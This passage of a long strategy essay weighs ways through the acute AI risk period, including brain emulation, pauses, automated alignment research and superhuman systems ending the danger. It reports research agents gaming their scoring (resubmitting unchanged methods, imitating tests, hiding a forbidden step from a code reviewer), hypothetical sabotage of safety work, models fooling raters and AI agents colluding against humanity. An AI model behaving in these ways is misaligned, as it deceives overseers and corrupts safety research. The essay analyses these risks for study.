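The emulated researchers' speed matters more than the total amount of work they do. Half a million ordinary researchers could also do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year, but they could not spend ten years on one result and then build on it within that year. Arbital calls the emulated work "unrushed serial research". Anything that depended on the outside world would seem very slow to the emulated researchers, however, and a one-month laboratory experiment would feel like 833 years.

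*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation could run at no more than about five times normal speed and would need around 20,000 H100s. The computer has to update every neuron once every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At five times normal speed, each update must finish within 20 microseconds, and the calculations alone take about 11 microseconds. At 10,000 times normal speed, each update would have to finish within 10 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel three metres.

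Fifty emulations at five times normal speed would do 250 researcher-years of work a year, 1/2,000 of Arbital's figure. Running them would take a million H100s and cost about $17.5 billion a year. Matching Arbital's total would take two billion H100s, about 100 times Epoch AI's count of the world's frontier AI chips. Better hardware might change these numbers greatly, but a halt that stopped work on better AI chips would also slow emulation.

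Arbital assumes that AI does the scanning. Without such help, Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He admits the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any particular scientist. It might have to learn alignment research from scratch.

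Emulation would therefore probably come too late if AI development continued at close to its present pace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches the same conclusion and argues that the case for emulation is strongest under a global moratorium. Governments could then spend far more on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the field has plenty of room to grow.

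### When a brain scan becomes dangerous

One of Arbital's examples of an existential catastrophe begins with a detailed scan of a human brain. The scan reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, and someone quickly uses them to build a misaligned AI. The builder would need to reproduce only the parts that make people capable, not a whole person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also attributes the harm to the research leading to emulation. It grants that a finished emulation would be more or less aligned, though an emulated person with great power and little connection to humanity would also be dangerous.

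The fly map shows how quickly such data can spread. Its makers published it for anyone to use, and within days a developer had connected a simulation of the network to the video game DOOM. The developer chose which neurons controlled which moves, so this was not a digital fly playing the game. But if scientists published a human map the same way, inspectors could not get it back.

During a halt, detailed human brain scans would have to be kept in guarded facilities, much like dangerous AI models. The risk from present research looks small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a $100 million investment would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. But a complete human brain scan might reveal much more than all the earlier work, so that estimate is a poor guide to the risk from one.

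### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, about 1.7 billion would die between 2027 and 2055, when the first selected children might begin their research. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing, and therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, because the calculation leaves out most people's aversion to gambling with their lives and compares launching now only with never launching.

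Waiting makes sense if it reduces the risk fast enough. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. If safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion *k* each year, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

With Bostrom's life expectancies, this gives the following waits.

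| Risk if launched today | Risk halves every year | Every 5 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | None |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.8 years | 5.9 years |
| 80% | 4.6 years | 12 years | 19 years |

In Bostrom's own versions, which also account for quality of life, risk aversion and changing rates of progress, the best delay is usually short. He often favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, because he expects safety research to go fastest at that point. This is nearly the reverse of an early halt, and it requires the developer to keep a dangerous system secure and resist using it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

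People would disagree about the right moment to launch even if they agreed on all the facts. If the risk halves every five years, someone who expects to live ten more years would do best to launch when it reaches 42%, while someone who expects to live 60 more should wait until it falls to 10%.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to cite the paper in support of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated ethical question and does not endorse it as the whole answer.

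The paper counts only the interests of people now alive, which excludes future generations. It also leaves out what living people want besides more years of life, such as for their children and culture to survive them. A parent might reasonably refuse a gamble that raised the whole family's life expectancy but had a one-in-three chance of killing them all.

A halt need not stop medical progress either. MIRI's draft would still allow AI for drug discovery, and *Keep The Future Human* argues that such specialised tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. That is optimistic, but every disease they cure would reduce the number of people who die during the delay. Bostrom calculates that if a treatment reduced age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would cause no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would without the treatment.

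Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, continue during a halt. If they carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year and superintelligence would remove them, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch it when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.001 / (0.001 + *k*), where *k* is the continuous annual rate at which that risk declines. If the AI risk starts at 50% and halves every five years, the best wait is about 31 years, compared with nine in the calculation for people now alive. If the other dangers add up to 0.5% a year, the best wait falls to about 19 years, before the first selected children would have finished school.

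## Using expert-level AI to lower the risk

Enhanced researchers would take decades to grow up. AI systems about as good as today's researchers may arrive much sooner, and developers could run thousands of copies of them. If these systems can do safety research, build defences and help governments reach agreements, humanity might get through the acute risk period without a very long halt or a decisive act by a superhuman system.

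### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that stopping everyone from building it would take a kind of international cooperation that has often failed. But he thought the idea of a pivotal act carried out with AI was misguided. In his view, aligned AI systems can greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive action:

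- They can advance alignment research.
- They can demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI would be.
- They can use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

Free energy here means unclaimed opportunities. The first AI system to outperform every human at trading shares could make a fortune, and a misaligned one could spend it on chips. If thousands of aligned systems already trade equally well, little easy money is left. The same applies to online work, idle computers and security holes. Using up these opportunities lowers the yearly hazard, but aligned systems have to keep doing it as AI improves. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith doubts that this is the best focus for safety efforts.

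Demonstrations mainly help gain time, by making governments and companies more willing to slow down. The incidents of 2026 were more vivid than most laboratory demonstrations, yet they led only to short pauses and a voluntary accord. Further demonstrations may do more, but relying on them would be unwise.

Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about timing. He expects AI to become good at research gradually, with no sudden threshold at which it starts improving itself. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He also doubts that a system would become very capable while hiding its abilities, because training favours systems that do impressive things. He expects that before anyone has an AI that can design nanotechnology, people will have seen one that can do something slightly less impressive. He concedes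 that none of this eliminates the alignment problem.

Like Critch, Christiano objected to the politics of pivotal acts. He argued that existing states would rightly see a laboratory able to carry one out as a threat to their existence, and that preferring this route to ordinary politics would require extreme confidence about what governments will and won't do. In the discussion of his post, he said MIRI seemed to think a strong world government was more likely to come from a laboratory taking over the world than from gradual political change or conflict between states. He disagreed, and complained that nobody had argued for this surprising claim.

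Christiano's account implies that AI labour will get humanity through the dangerous years, but that lasting safety will depend on political institutions. He thinks stronger international agreements, and perhaps a world government, will eventually be necessary to control destructive technologies. Until then, he expects societies to rely on defensive technology, laws and narrower treaties.

A critic in the same discussion objected that aligned systems as capable as the unaligned ones would not be enough if attacking is easier than defending. Christiano replied that vulnerability would rise gradually, and that the time available to prepare should be measured by how much thinking gets done. By that measure, if aligned AI does a century's worth of thinking in two years, society has had a century to prepare. This is reasonable for research and planning, but vaccine trials, elections and treaty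 ratification would not speed up nearly as much.

### Automated alignment research

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. AI systems already do parts of it, such as checking other models' reasoning for signs of cheating. In the future, they might also generate ideas, criticise them, run experiments and interpret the results. Partial success would lower the risk from each new system, and full success could end the acute risk period, provided every developer able to build a dangerous system used the resulting method.

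In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI can do now. They chose ten known failures of language models, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests, and the agents could see one another's results before they tried again.

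The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, so that agents could not neglect a difficult test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The rules forbade agents from copying the behaviour of stronger models or training on test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

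The best methods reduced all ten failures, worked on a test the agents didn't know about, and remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every case. Training against a single test did not produce such general improvements.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the result on every test while preserving general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

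Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not try out their ideas and revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, random measurement error would make the best one look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. We can fairly conclude that agents can cheaply find promising repairs when someone has already defined the fault and built good tests for it.

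In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task without a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on the same Claude model had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for chips, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

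The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design.

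Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues got similar results on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, so the failures were probably not specific to one system. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

In the two experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did well when it had a score to track its progress, and badly when it had to judge its progress for itself. Repairing known faults in existing models is more like the first task. The work that would end the acute risk period, figuring out how to align a system that doesn't exist yet, is more like the second.

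### Whether capability research gains as much

AI that speeds up safety research will presumably also speed up work on making AI more powerful. That work may speed up more than safety research, because developers can easily measure their progress and can earn a lot of money from it.

*AI for AI safety* describes this as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next generation safe, estimate its dangers and hold back development when necessary. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it.

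Suppose that at today's pace researchers would need *C* years to build a superhuman system and *S* years to learn how to align it. If AI makes capability research *a* times as fast and safety research *b* times as fast, developers have to pause for

S/b − C/a years

to let the safety work finish first. If this number is zero or negative, they need no pause. The table uses a *C* of 5 and an *S* of 10.

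| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of safety research | Superhuman system possible after | Alignment solved after | Necessary pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 6 months | 40 months | 34 months |
| 10-fold | 20-fold | 6 months | 6 months | None |

If both kinds of research speed up equally, the dangerous system still comes first, so AI labour alone doesn't solve the problem. But the necessary pause shrinks from five years to six months, which governments or companies seem much more likely to accept. This shorter pause is the best reply to the objection, but it depends on somebody pausing and on safety research speeding up by a comparable amount. In the third row, safety research gains much less, and the pause has to last almost three years.

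For the same reason, Carlsmith suggests that people who can slow development for only a limited time should do so once AI is very useful for safety work but still cannot disempower humanity. He calls this range the "sweet spot", and it exists only if the threshold *U* lies below *D*. A year's pause before AI can help gains a year of ordinary research, but the same pause in the sweet spot might gain ten years' worth.

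Waiting for the sweet spot is risky, though. Developers who race towards it may not recognise it, or may be unable to stop when they get there. Carlsmith also notes that early restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments would have practised it and built the necessary institutions. A critic of his essay pointed out that developers differ in how capable a system they can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

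Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people can bring particular safety tools forward by months, or in some cases years, rather than wait for general AI progress to produce them. They can collect good training examples, build performance tests, and persuade companies to reserve computing power for the work. A few months may be enough to get a defence ready before the threat it is meant to counter. Some of these tools would also do little to advance AI capabilities. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of software that helps people negotiate.

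### Whether people could check the work

Alignment research by AI is useful only if people can tell good work from bad. Yudkowsky doubts they can. Christiano answers that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. For example, someone who couldn't invent a new battery can still measure how long it lasts.

People can check a large part of alignment research by rerunning experiments, testing predictions about a model's inner workings or having a computer check proofs. Carlsmith counts experimental feedback and formal methods among the most important things that make a field easy to verify. But nobody can directly test whether a training method will keep a far more capable system aligned, because that system does not exist yet. If people build it to find out and the method fails, the result may be fatal.

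Christiano's best reply is that developers can avoid making this leap all at once by training systems continuously as capability rises. A method then has to work only on a system slightly stronger than the ones they have already tested. Researchers can check each next step with help from AI systems that have proved trustworthy.

This plan fails if any step fails, so each step must be very reliable. If reaching a superhuman system takes ten steps and each independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. At 99% per step, that chance rises to about 90%. Detecting and correcting mistakes along the way would improve these odds. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a procedure for this, in which developers would audit a model with several methods during training. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier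 version and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change their plans.

A misaligned system might also sabotage the research on purpose. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls this "differential sabotage", because such a system might work hard on capabilities but secretly do worse on safety. Developers could check for this by giving the system safety problems whose answers they already know, mixed in with real ones. This would expose careless sabotage, but a clever system might recognise the test problems.

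Even without such a plan, AI agents doing research sometimes cheat. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a monitoring system checked 1,601 of the agents' attempts and flagged cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Others built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The 2.4% figure doesn't include any cheating the monitor missed.

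People who find this hopeless usually conclude that human researchers must make a radical advance in alignment before AI can safely help. MIRI's leaders go further and want enhanced humans to make that advance. Carlsmith thinks it would be very foolish to give up on AI labour before anyone has seriously tried to use it well. The objection to relying on AI rules out accepting an AI system's assurance that a superhuman successor is safe. It is much weaker against using AI first for work that people can check, especially if that work produces better ways of checking the rest.

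### Securing software and infrastructure

AI systems can search programs for flaws, write repairs and, in some cases, prove mathematically that a program does only what its specification allows. Securing the world's computers in this way lowers the yearly risk from rogue AI. It also provides more time, because protecting models from theft preserves the lead of any developer willing to go slowly.

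The usual objection is that a defender has to repair every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a widely used system has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and that defenders run 10,000 copies of an AI system to look for them while a rogue AI runs 100 equally good copies. The defenders find any given flaw first with probability

10,000 / (10,000 + 100) = 99%.

The rogue AI still finds about ten flaws first, which may be enough. But suppose the defenders get a three-month head start and find half of the remaining flaws each month. Only 125 are left when the rogue AI begins to search, and it finds only about one of them first. Early access to the best systems can therefore matter more than having more copies, and governments could require companies to give defenders that access.

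This helps less if nobody installs the repairs. A hospital may take months to update its equipment, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Proving important programs correct would be better than repairing them one flaw at a time, because it can exclude a whole class of attacks. But a proof covers only the properties people thought to specify, and it does not stop an attacker from bribing or deceiving an employee.

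### Defence against engineered disease

An AI system, or a person with its help, might design a virus that kills a large part of humanity. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose using AI to screen out orders for the DNA of such a virus and to detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. AI could also help develop cheap tests, better masks, faster vaccines and far-UVC lamps, which kill germs in the air.

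Early detection is valuable because infections grow exponentially. If they double every three days, health workers who find an outbreak two weeks earlier have about 1/25 as many cases to trace. An attacker who releases the virus in many cities at once removes much of this advantage.

An attacker has to design a virus, get the materials, make the virus, keep the work secret and release it, so defenders only need to stop the attack at one of these five stages. If they have a 40% chance of doing so at each stage, only about 8% of attacks succeed. This is a good reply to the objection about weak points when attackers are rare, but with 100 attempts a year, about eight would still succeed.

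Biological defence lowers the hazard but doesn't end the acute risk period, and it still matters how many people have access to dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios about AI, thinks attackers have a large advantage with bioweapons. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the group recommends substantial defences but would much rather prevent an attack, and it opposes publishing the most capable models partly for this reason.

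### Verification, negotiation and forecasting

Governments that intend to comply with the agreement may still refuse inspections, because a rival's inspector could learn unrelated secrets from their data centres. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest using an AI inspector that both sides trust not to leak secrets. It could read all the code on a data centre's computers, report only whether it had found forbidden training, and then be erased.

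Such tools could turn an unstable agreement into a stable one. In the earlier game between two evenly matched countries, a secret breakout stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded 62.5%, so an inspector that raised this chance from 50% to 70% would be enough to deter one. Verification by itself only gives countries more time, though, and each country would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector. The inspector could also check only sites that somebody had found.

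AI could also help with negotiation. Suppose the United States would accept a compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP or lower, and China one of 10²⁴ or higher, but neither wants to reveal how far it would go. A trusted AI mediator could learn both positions in confidence and propose a number between them. It could also consider far more possible bargains than diplomats have time for. Mediation helps only if there is a bargain that both sides prefer to racing.

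Better forecasting might help governments agree on how large the danger is. As in the earlier game, a single government that thinks the danger is small can keep a race going. If an AI forecaster had been right about many other questions, both governments might trust its estimate. Forecasting suits AI quite well because developers can train a system on questions that have since been answered. But nobody can score a forecaster's record on human extinction, and a system that predicts elections well may still be wrong about superintelligence. Forecasts can also help a company decide when to stop, so they may lower the hazard directly as well as gain time.

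These tools can also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that better coordination could help a small group seize power and keep it. Tools that let people make unbreakable commitments could lead to a race to extort others, or could lock in decisions before humanity is wise enough to make them.

### A plan for strong political will

How much all of this can achieve depends on how far governments and companies are willing to slow down. The most detailed plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), assumes they are very willing. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ryan Greenblatt, who has also worked on strategies for keeping AI useful while it is still controllable, wrote *AI 2040* with five others. His co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

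In the scenario's "Plan A", the two countries declare their chips and stop training new models while they negotiate. They then resume training under a system called Total Research Transparency. Every leading company publishes its algorithms and gives others access to its models, but keeps the trained weights secret so nobody can use them in a covert project. As the models become more trustworthy, they do more of the alignment research. AI still advances under this plan, though more slowly, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans still have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

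Each country also builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, the Chinese ones in Canada and the American ones in Mongolia. If the agreement collapses, each is supposed to destroy its own chips before the other can take them.

The main alternative in the scenario is "Plan S", a complete stop. The AI Futures Project thinks this might be the better plan, but expects that even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race. The choice depends partly on how stable an agreement would be, because a fragile one leaves less time for human research and makes help from stronger AI more urgent. It also depends on whether stronger AI would help with safety more than it would add to the danger.

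A serious weakness of Plan A is that it calls for more data centres. If the agreement failed and the countries did not destroy their chips, a race would start with far more compute than before. Larsen accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern, inspections are reliable and the promise to destroy the chips is credible. Someone who worked on the scenario for months would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which he thinks might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

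### What less political will would buy

Weaker commitments gain much less time, and AI cannot fully make up for it if people have to check the results. Suppose AI does most alignment research *a* times as fast as people do, but a share *h* of the work takes human judgement and cannot be sped up. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/a).

If *h* is 20% and *a* is 10, the factor is about 3.6. Work that takes ten years at today's pace would take 2.8 years. Making the AI 100 times as fast as people would shorten this only to 2.1 years, because two years of human checking remain.

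The table shows how much safety research each level of political will might allow. The first two rows assume that the leader uses up its whole lead, with each lead taken from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Who slows down | Time gained | Research done, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| One company with a three-month lead | 3 months | 0.9 |
| All American companies, seven months ahead of China's | 7 months | 2.1 |
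| The United States, China and other capable states | 10 years | 36 |

If alignment takes ten years at today's pace, only the international agreement is enough. If it takes one or two, the American government could gain enough time without China, though it would still have to get other developers to adopt the solution. A lead can also be used only once, and it disappears early if someone steals the leader's models.

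If a company's leaders will not give up any of their lead, employees who worry about the danger can still use AI to monitor the company's models, repair known failures and tighten security. This lowers the risk from that company but not from others. Outside the companies, people can build tools for biological defence, forecasting and verification without anyone's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often requires broad agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore think that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

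## Ending the period with a superhuman system

If nobody slows down for more than a few months, people will not have time to check enough of an expert-level system's research to make its successors safe. A superhuman system might get around this problem by ending the danger itself. It could invent a technology that human experts can't, such as a fast way to emulate researchers. It could monitor the world's chips more closely than any inspection agency could, or find a treaty that every capable state prefers to racing. It might do this before rivals build a dangerous system of their own.

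The system can finish in time only if the project has a long enough lead over its rivals. Suppose the decisive work would take human experts 20 years, the system works 100 times as fast, and building and installing the result takes another two months. The total is then 4.4 months. A project with a seven-month lead would have 2.6 months left to make the system safe, while a three-month lead would be too short to finish the work at all. A two-year lead would leave more than a year and a half for safety.

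The system may also be less decisive than this. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists several possible outcomes of building AGI. In one, "not much" happens because bottlenecks slow further progress and competitors soon catch up.

### The rest of MIRI's chain

MIRI's 2017 chain leads to a project of this kind. Step four is a technology that removes the danger, and step five is using AGI systems directed at particular tasks to develop it. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. It thought that if people could use early AGI safely at all, a project could end the period by having it carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The builder might be anything from a small start-up to a large multinational collaboration.

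Step six is "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities it needs to end the period. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and keep its capabilities to a minimum. It added a note saying so after some readers took the term to mean *minimally aligned*, as if developers should do as little alignment work as possible before switching the system on.

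Step seven has two parts. The first is an "operationally adequate" project with a technological lead. Such a project keeps its research secret and secure, has enough resources, and heavily prioritizes alignment. Its leaders are trustworthy and committed to the common good, and its staff look for hidden flaws as good security engineers do. The lead must be long enough for the project to spend substantial time on safety.

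The second part is that the developers understand the system as they build it. They should know which problem each component is working on and how the components interact, much as the designers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. They should also reject any change that would make the system impossible to explain.

In step eight, leading researchers steer the field towards designs that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI doubted that people could align most other designs afterwards without delays of several years. Developers have instead largely trained enormous neural networks and then tried to find out how they work, with only partial success. If MIRI was right about the delays, a project with a seven-month lead does not have time to start again with a better design. This makes MIRI's later support for a halt easier to understand.

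### Why limited capability should make alignment easier

Every capability that developers add is another thing that can go wrong. A system that designs a brain scanner needs knowledge of physics, engineering and biology, but not of how to win an election or what the best long-run future looks like. People can leave the question about the future for the stable period. A less capable system is also more similar to the systems on which developers have already tested their methods.

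MIRI staff wanted the system's limits to come from how it reasons. In the designs they found promising, the system never searches for solutions to problems outside its task. A system that does search for such solutions, and fails only because it lacks hardware, may succeed once someone adds more. Developers should also build the system to fail safely if it turns out to be more capable than they intended.

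A critic of MIRI's strategy suspected that limited systems might be harder to align. Even a request to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects involves a great deal of what people care about, because "undesirable" covers so much. The critic suggested that an agent's goal may have a short mathematical definition, so a system that works out what people want and pursues it might be easier to build.

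Yudkowsky replied that people do not have a well-defined set of goals that a system could simply read. Developers would have to teach it their values with data collected while its intelligence is at a safe level, and a system can score well on such data by fooling the people who rate its answers. This is a good reply, at least when time is short. If a system gets human values 95% right and then runs the entire future, the missing 5% could be terrible. If people survive a mistake of the same size by a limited system, they still get to make most decisions themselves.

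### A task, a ban or a handover

People could use a superhuman system to end the period in three ways.

| Use of the system | What people must get right | What must still hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One bounded task, such as designing a brain scanner | The choice of task, limits on how the system does it, and a reliable stop | The result must keep dangerous projects from succeeding |
| Enforcing a lasting ban on dangerous AI | Detection, restraint in using force, and control of the system for as long as the ban lasts | Someone must be able to end the ban safely |
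| Gradual handover to AI successors | The alignment of each generation, and the pace at which people give up control | The successors must still care about people when nobody can overrule them |

The bounded task requires the least alignment, because the system only has to behave well for a short time. However, it is hard to find a task that would end the risk period by itself. A brain scanner would eventually give humanity better researchers, but it would not stop a rival from building a dangerous system in the meantime. People would also need either a second task that stops rivals or an agreement with them.

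Yudkowsky expected in 2017 that the first limited system would have to keep running. It would not be able to defend against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent anyone from building one. It would also be too crude to monitor other AGI projects discreetly while leaving them free to do useful work. The operators would find it simpler and safer to run other people's requests on their own system, which would give the operators a veto over every use of advanced AI.

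The bounded task would then have become a lasting ban, which is much harder to get right. If the system or its operators have a 1% chance of failing disastrously each year, they have a 74% chance of getting through a 30-year ban. Reducing the yearly chance to 0.1% raises this to 97%. The operators could also veto brain emulation, intelligence enhancement and better AI, which are the ways out of the ban. If they refused all of these, or decided that emulated people had no rights, the loss could be permanent even though the system had done exactly what they asked.

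In a gradual handover, AI systems take over more and more of research, oversight and eventually governing, and each generation helps to align the next. People can correct mistakes in the early generations, and no single system has to overpower the world. But this process has no natural end, and the risks add up. If each generation has a 5% chance of going irretrievably wrong, the chance that none of the first 20 does is 36%. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance of avoiding such a failure never falls below 90%. A handover is a reasonable plan only if each generation aligns its successor more reliably than the last one did.

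### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's main objection to all such plans is that alignment has to work on the first critical try, the first time a misaligned system would be able to kill everyone. Developers can learn from earlier failures but not from a failure on that try.

*Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to receive software updates by radio, so engineers could repair some faults from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The update had destroyed the means of correcting mistakes, and an AI system's off switch could be lost in the same way.

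NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours probably leaked past a valve, collected during 11 months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of flight. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less than NASA understood its probes, and that the step from harmless systems to lethal ones is much larger than the step from a test chamber into space.

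Carlsmith doubts that needing to succeed the first time is alarming in itself. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that someone who drinks from a new bottle of water also has only one chance not to be poisoned, but the water is almost certainly safe. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, because they had learned enough from less dangerous missions.

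Both sides agree that developers can learn something from weaker systems, but they disagree about whether it will be enough. Suppose tests have reduced the risk from familiar kinds of failure to 1%, but there is a 30% chance that superhuman ability causes a fatal kind of failure that never appeared in weaker systems. The total risk is about 31%, and perfect tests for the familiar kinds would reduce it only to 30%.

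Good behaviour in present systems is therefore limited reassurance. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned but still considers the problem unsolved. Looking inside a system may help more than further tests of its behaviour. One reader of Yudkowsky's post placed much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what a model is computing, reasoning that catching a system as it starts to go wrong can turn a fatal failure into an ordinary one. MIRI's demand that developers understand their system serves the same purpose.

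Carlsmith would rather avoid some critical tries than have to pass them. He defines critical tries by when AI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. A single agent might have this ability, or a group of agents might have it only if they coordinated. Humanity might also lose control because many agents sought power independently, at about the same time or over a longer period.

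He thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent from gaining such an advantage. But much of that strength would probably come from other AI agents, which might join forces against humanity. People could try to stop them from communicating secretly, though this would be difficult with highly superhuman agents. Even agents that never communicate might act together if a war, or a revolt by one of them, gave them all an opportunity.

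A system that can stop every rival project almost certainly has a decisive advantage on its own, so anyone who uses one for a bounded task or a ban has to succeed at the most dangerous kind of attempt. A gradual handover might avoid that attempt, but it makes the dangers from many agents much harder to avoid.

### The conditions today

In 2017 MIRI wrote that no existing project met all of its conditions, though it saw ways for projects to meet them. Yudkowsky's standard at the time included a two-year lead. He expected the project to spend at least a year with a system that it could not yet align well enough to use, but that would destroy the world if someone removed its safeguards. He thought that a leak of the code during that year would be fatal, and that even a leak of the main ideas might let others build a dangerous system with a tenth of the work.

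No company now seems close to this standard. By Epoch AI's count, the longest lead of any model since GPT-4 was little more than three months, about an eighth of what the standard requires. The escape at OpenAI and Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause also count against those companies. Yudkowsky, who is not a neutral judge, compared AI companies to medieval alchemists in 2026 and wrote that the Soviet engineers behind the Chernobyl reactor took their work far more seriously.

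Meeting some of the conditions also makes others harder to meet. For example, secrecy helps protect a project's research from theft, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the project's leaders deserve their trust.

### Attacks by rivals

The closer a project comes to success, the more reason rival states have to sabotage or attack it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that a project run directly by the US government plan for such threats from the beginning. The project should work out how to use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, ending other states' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

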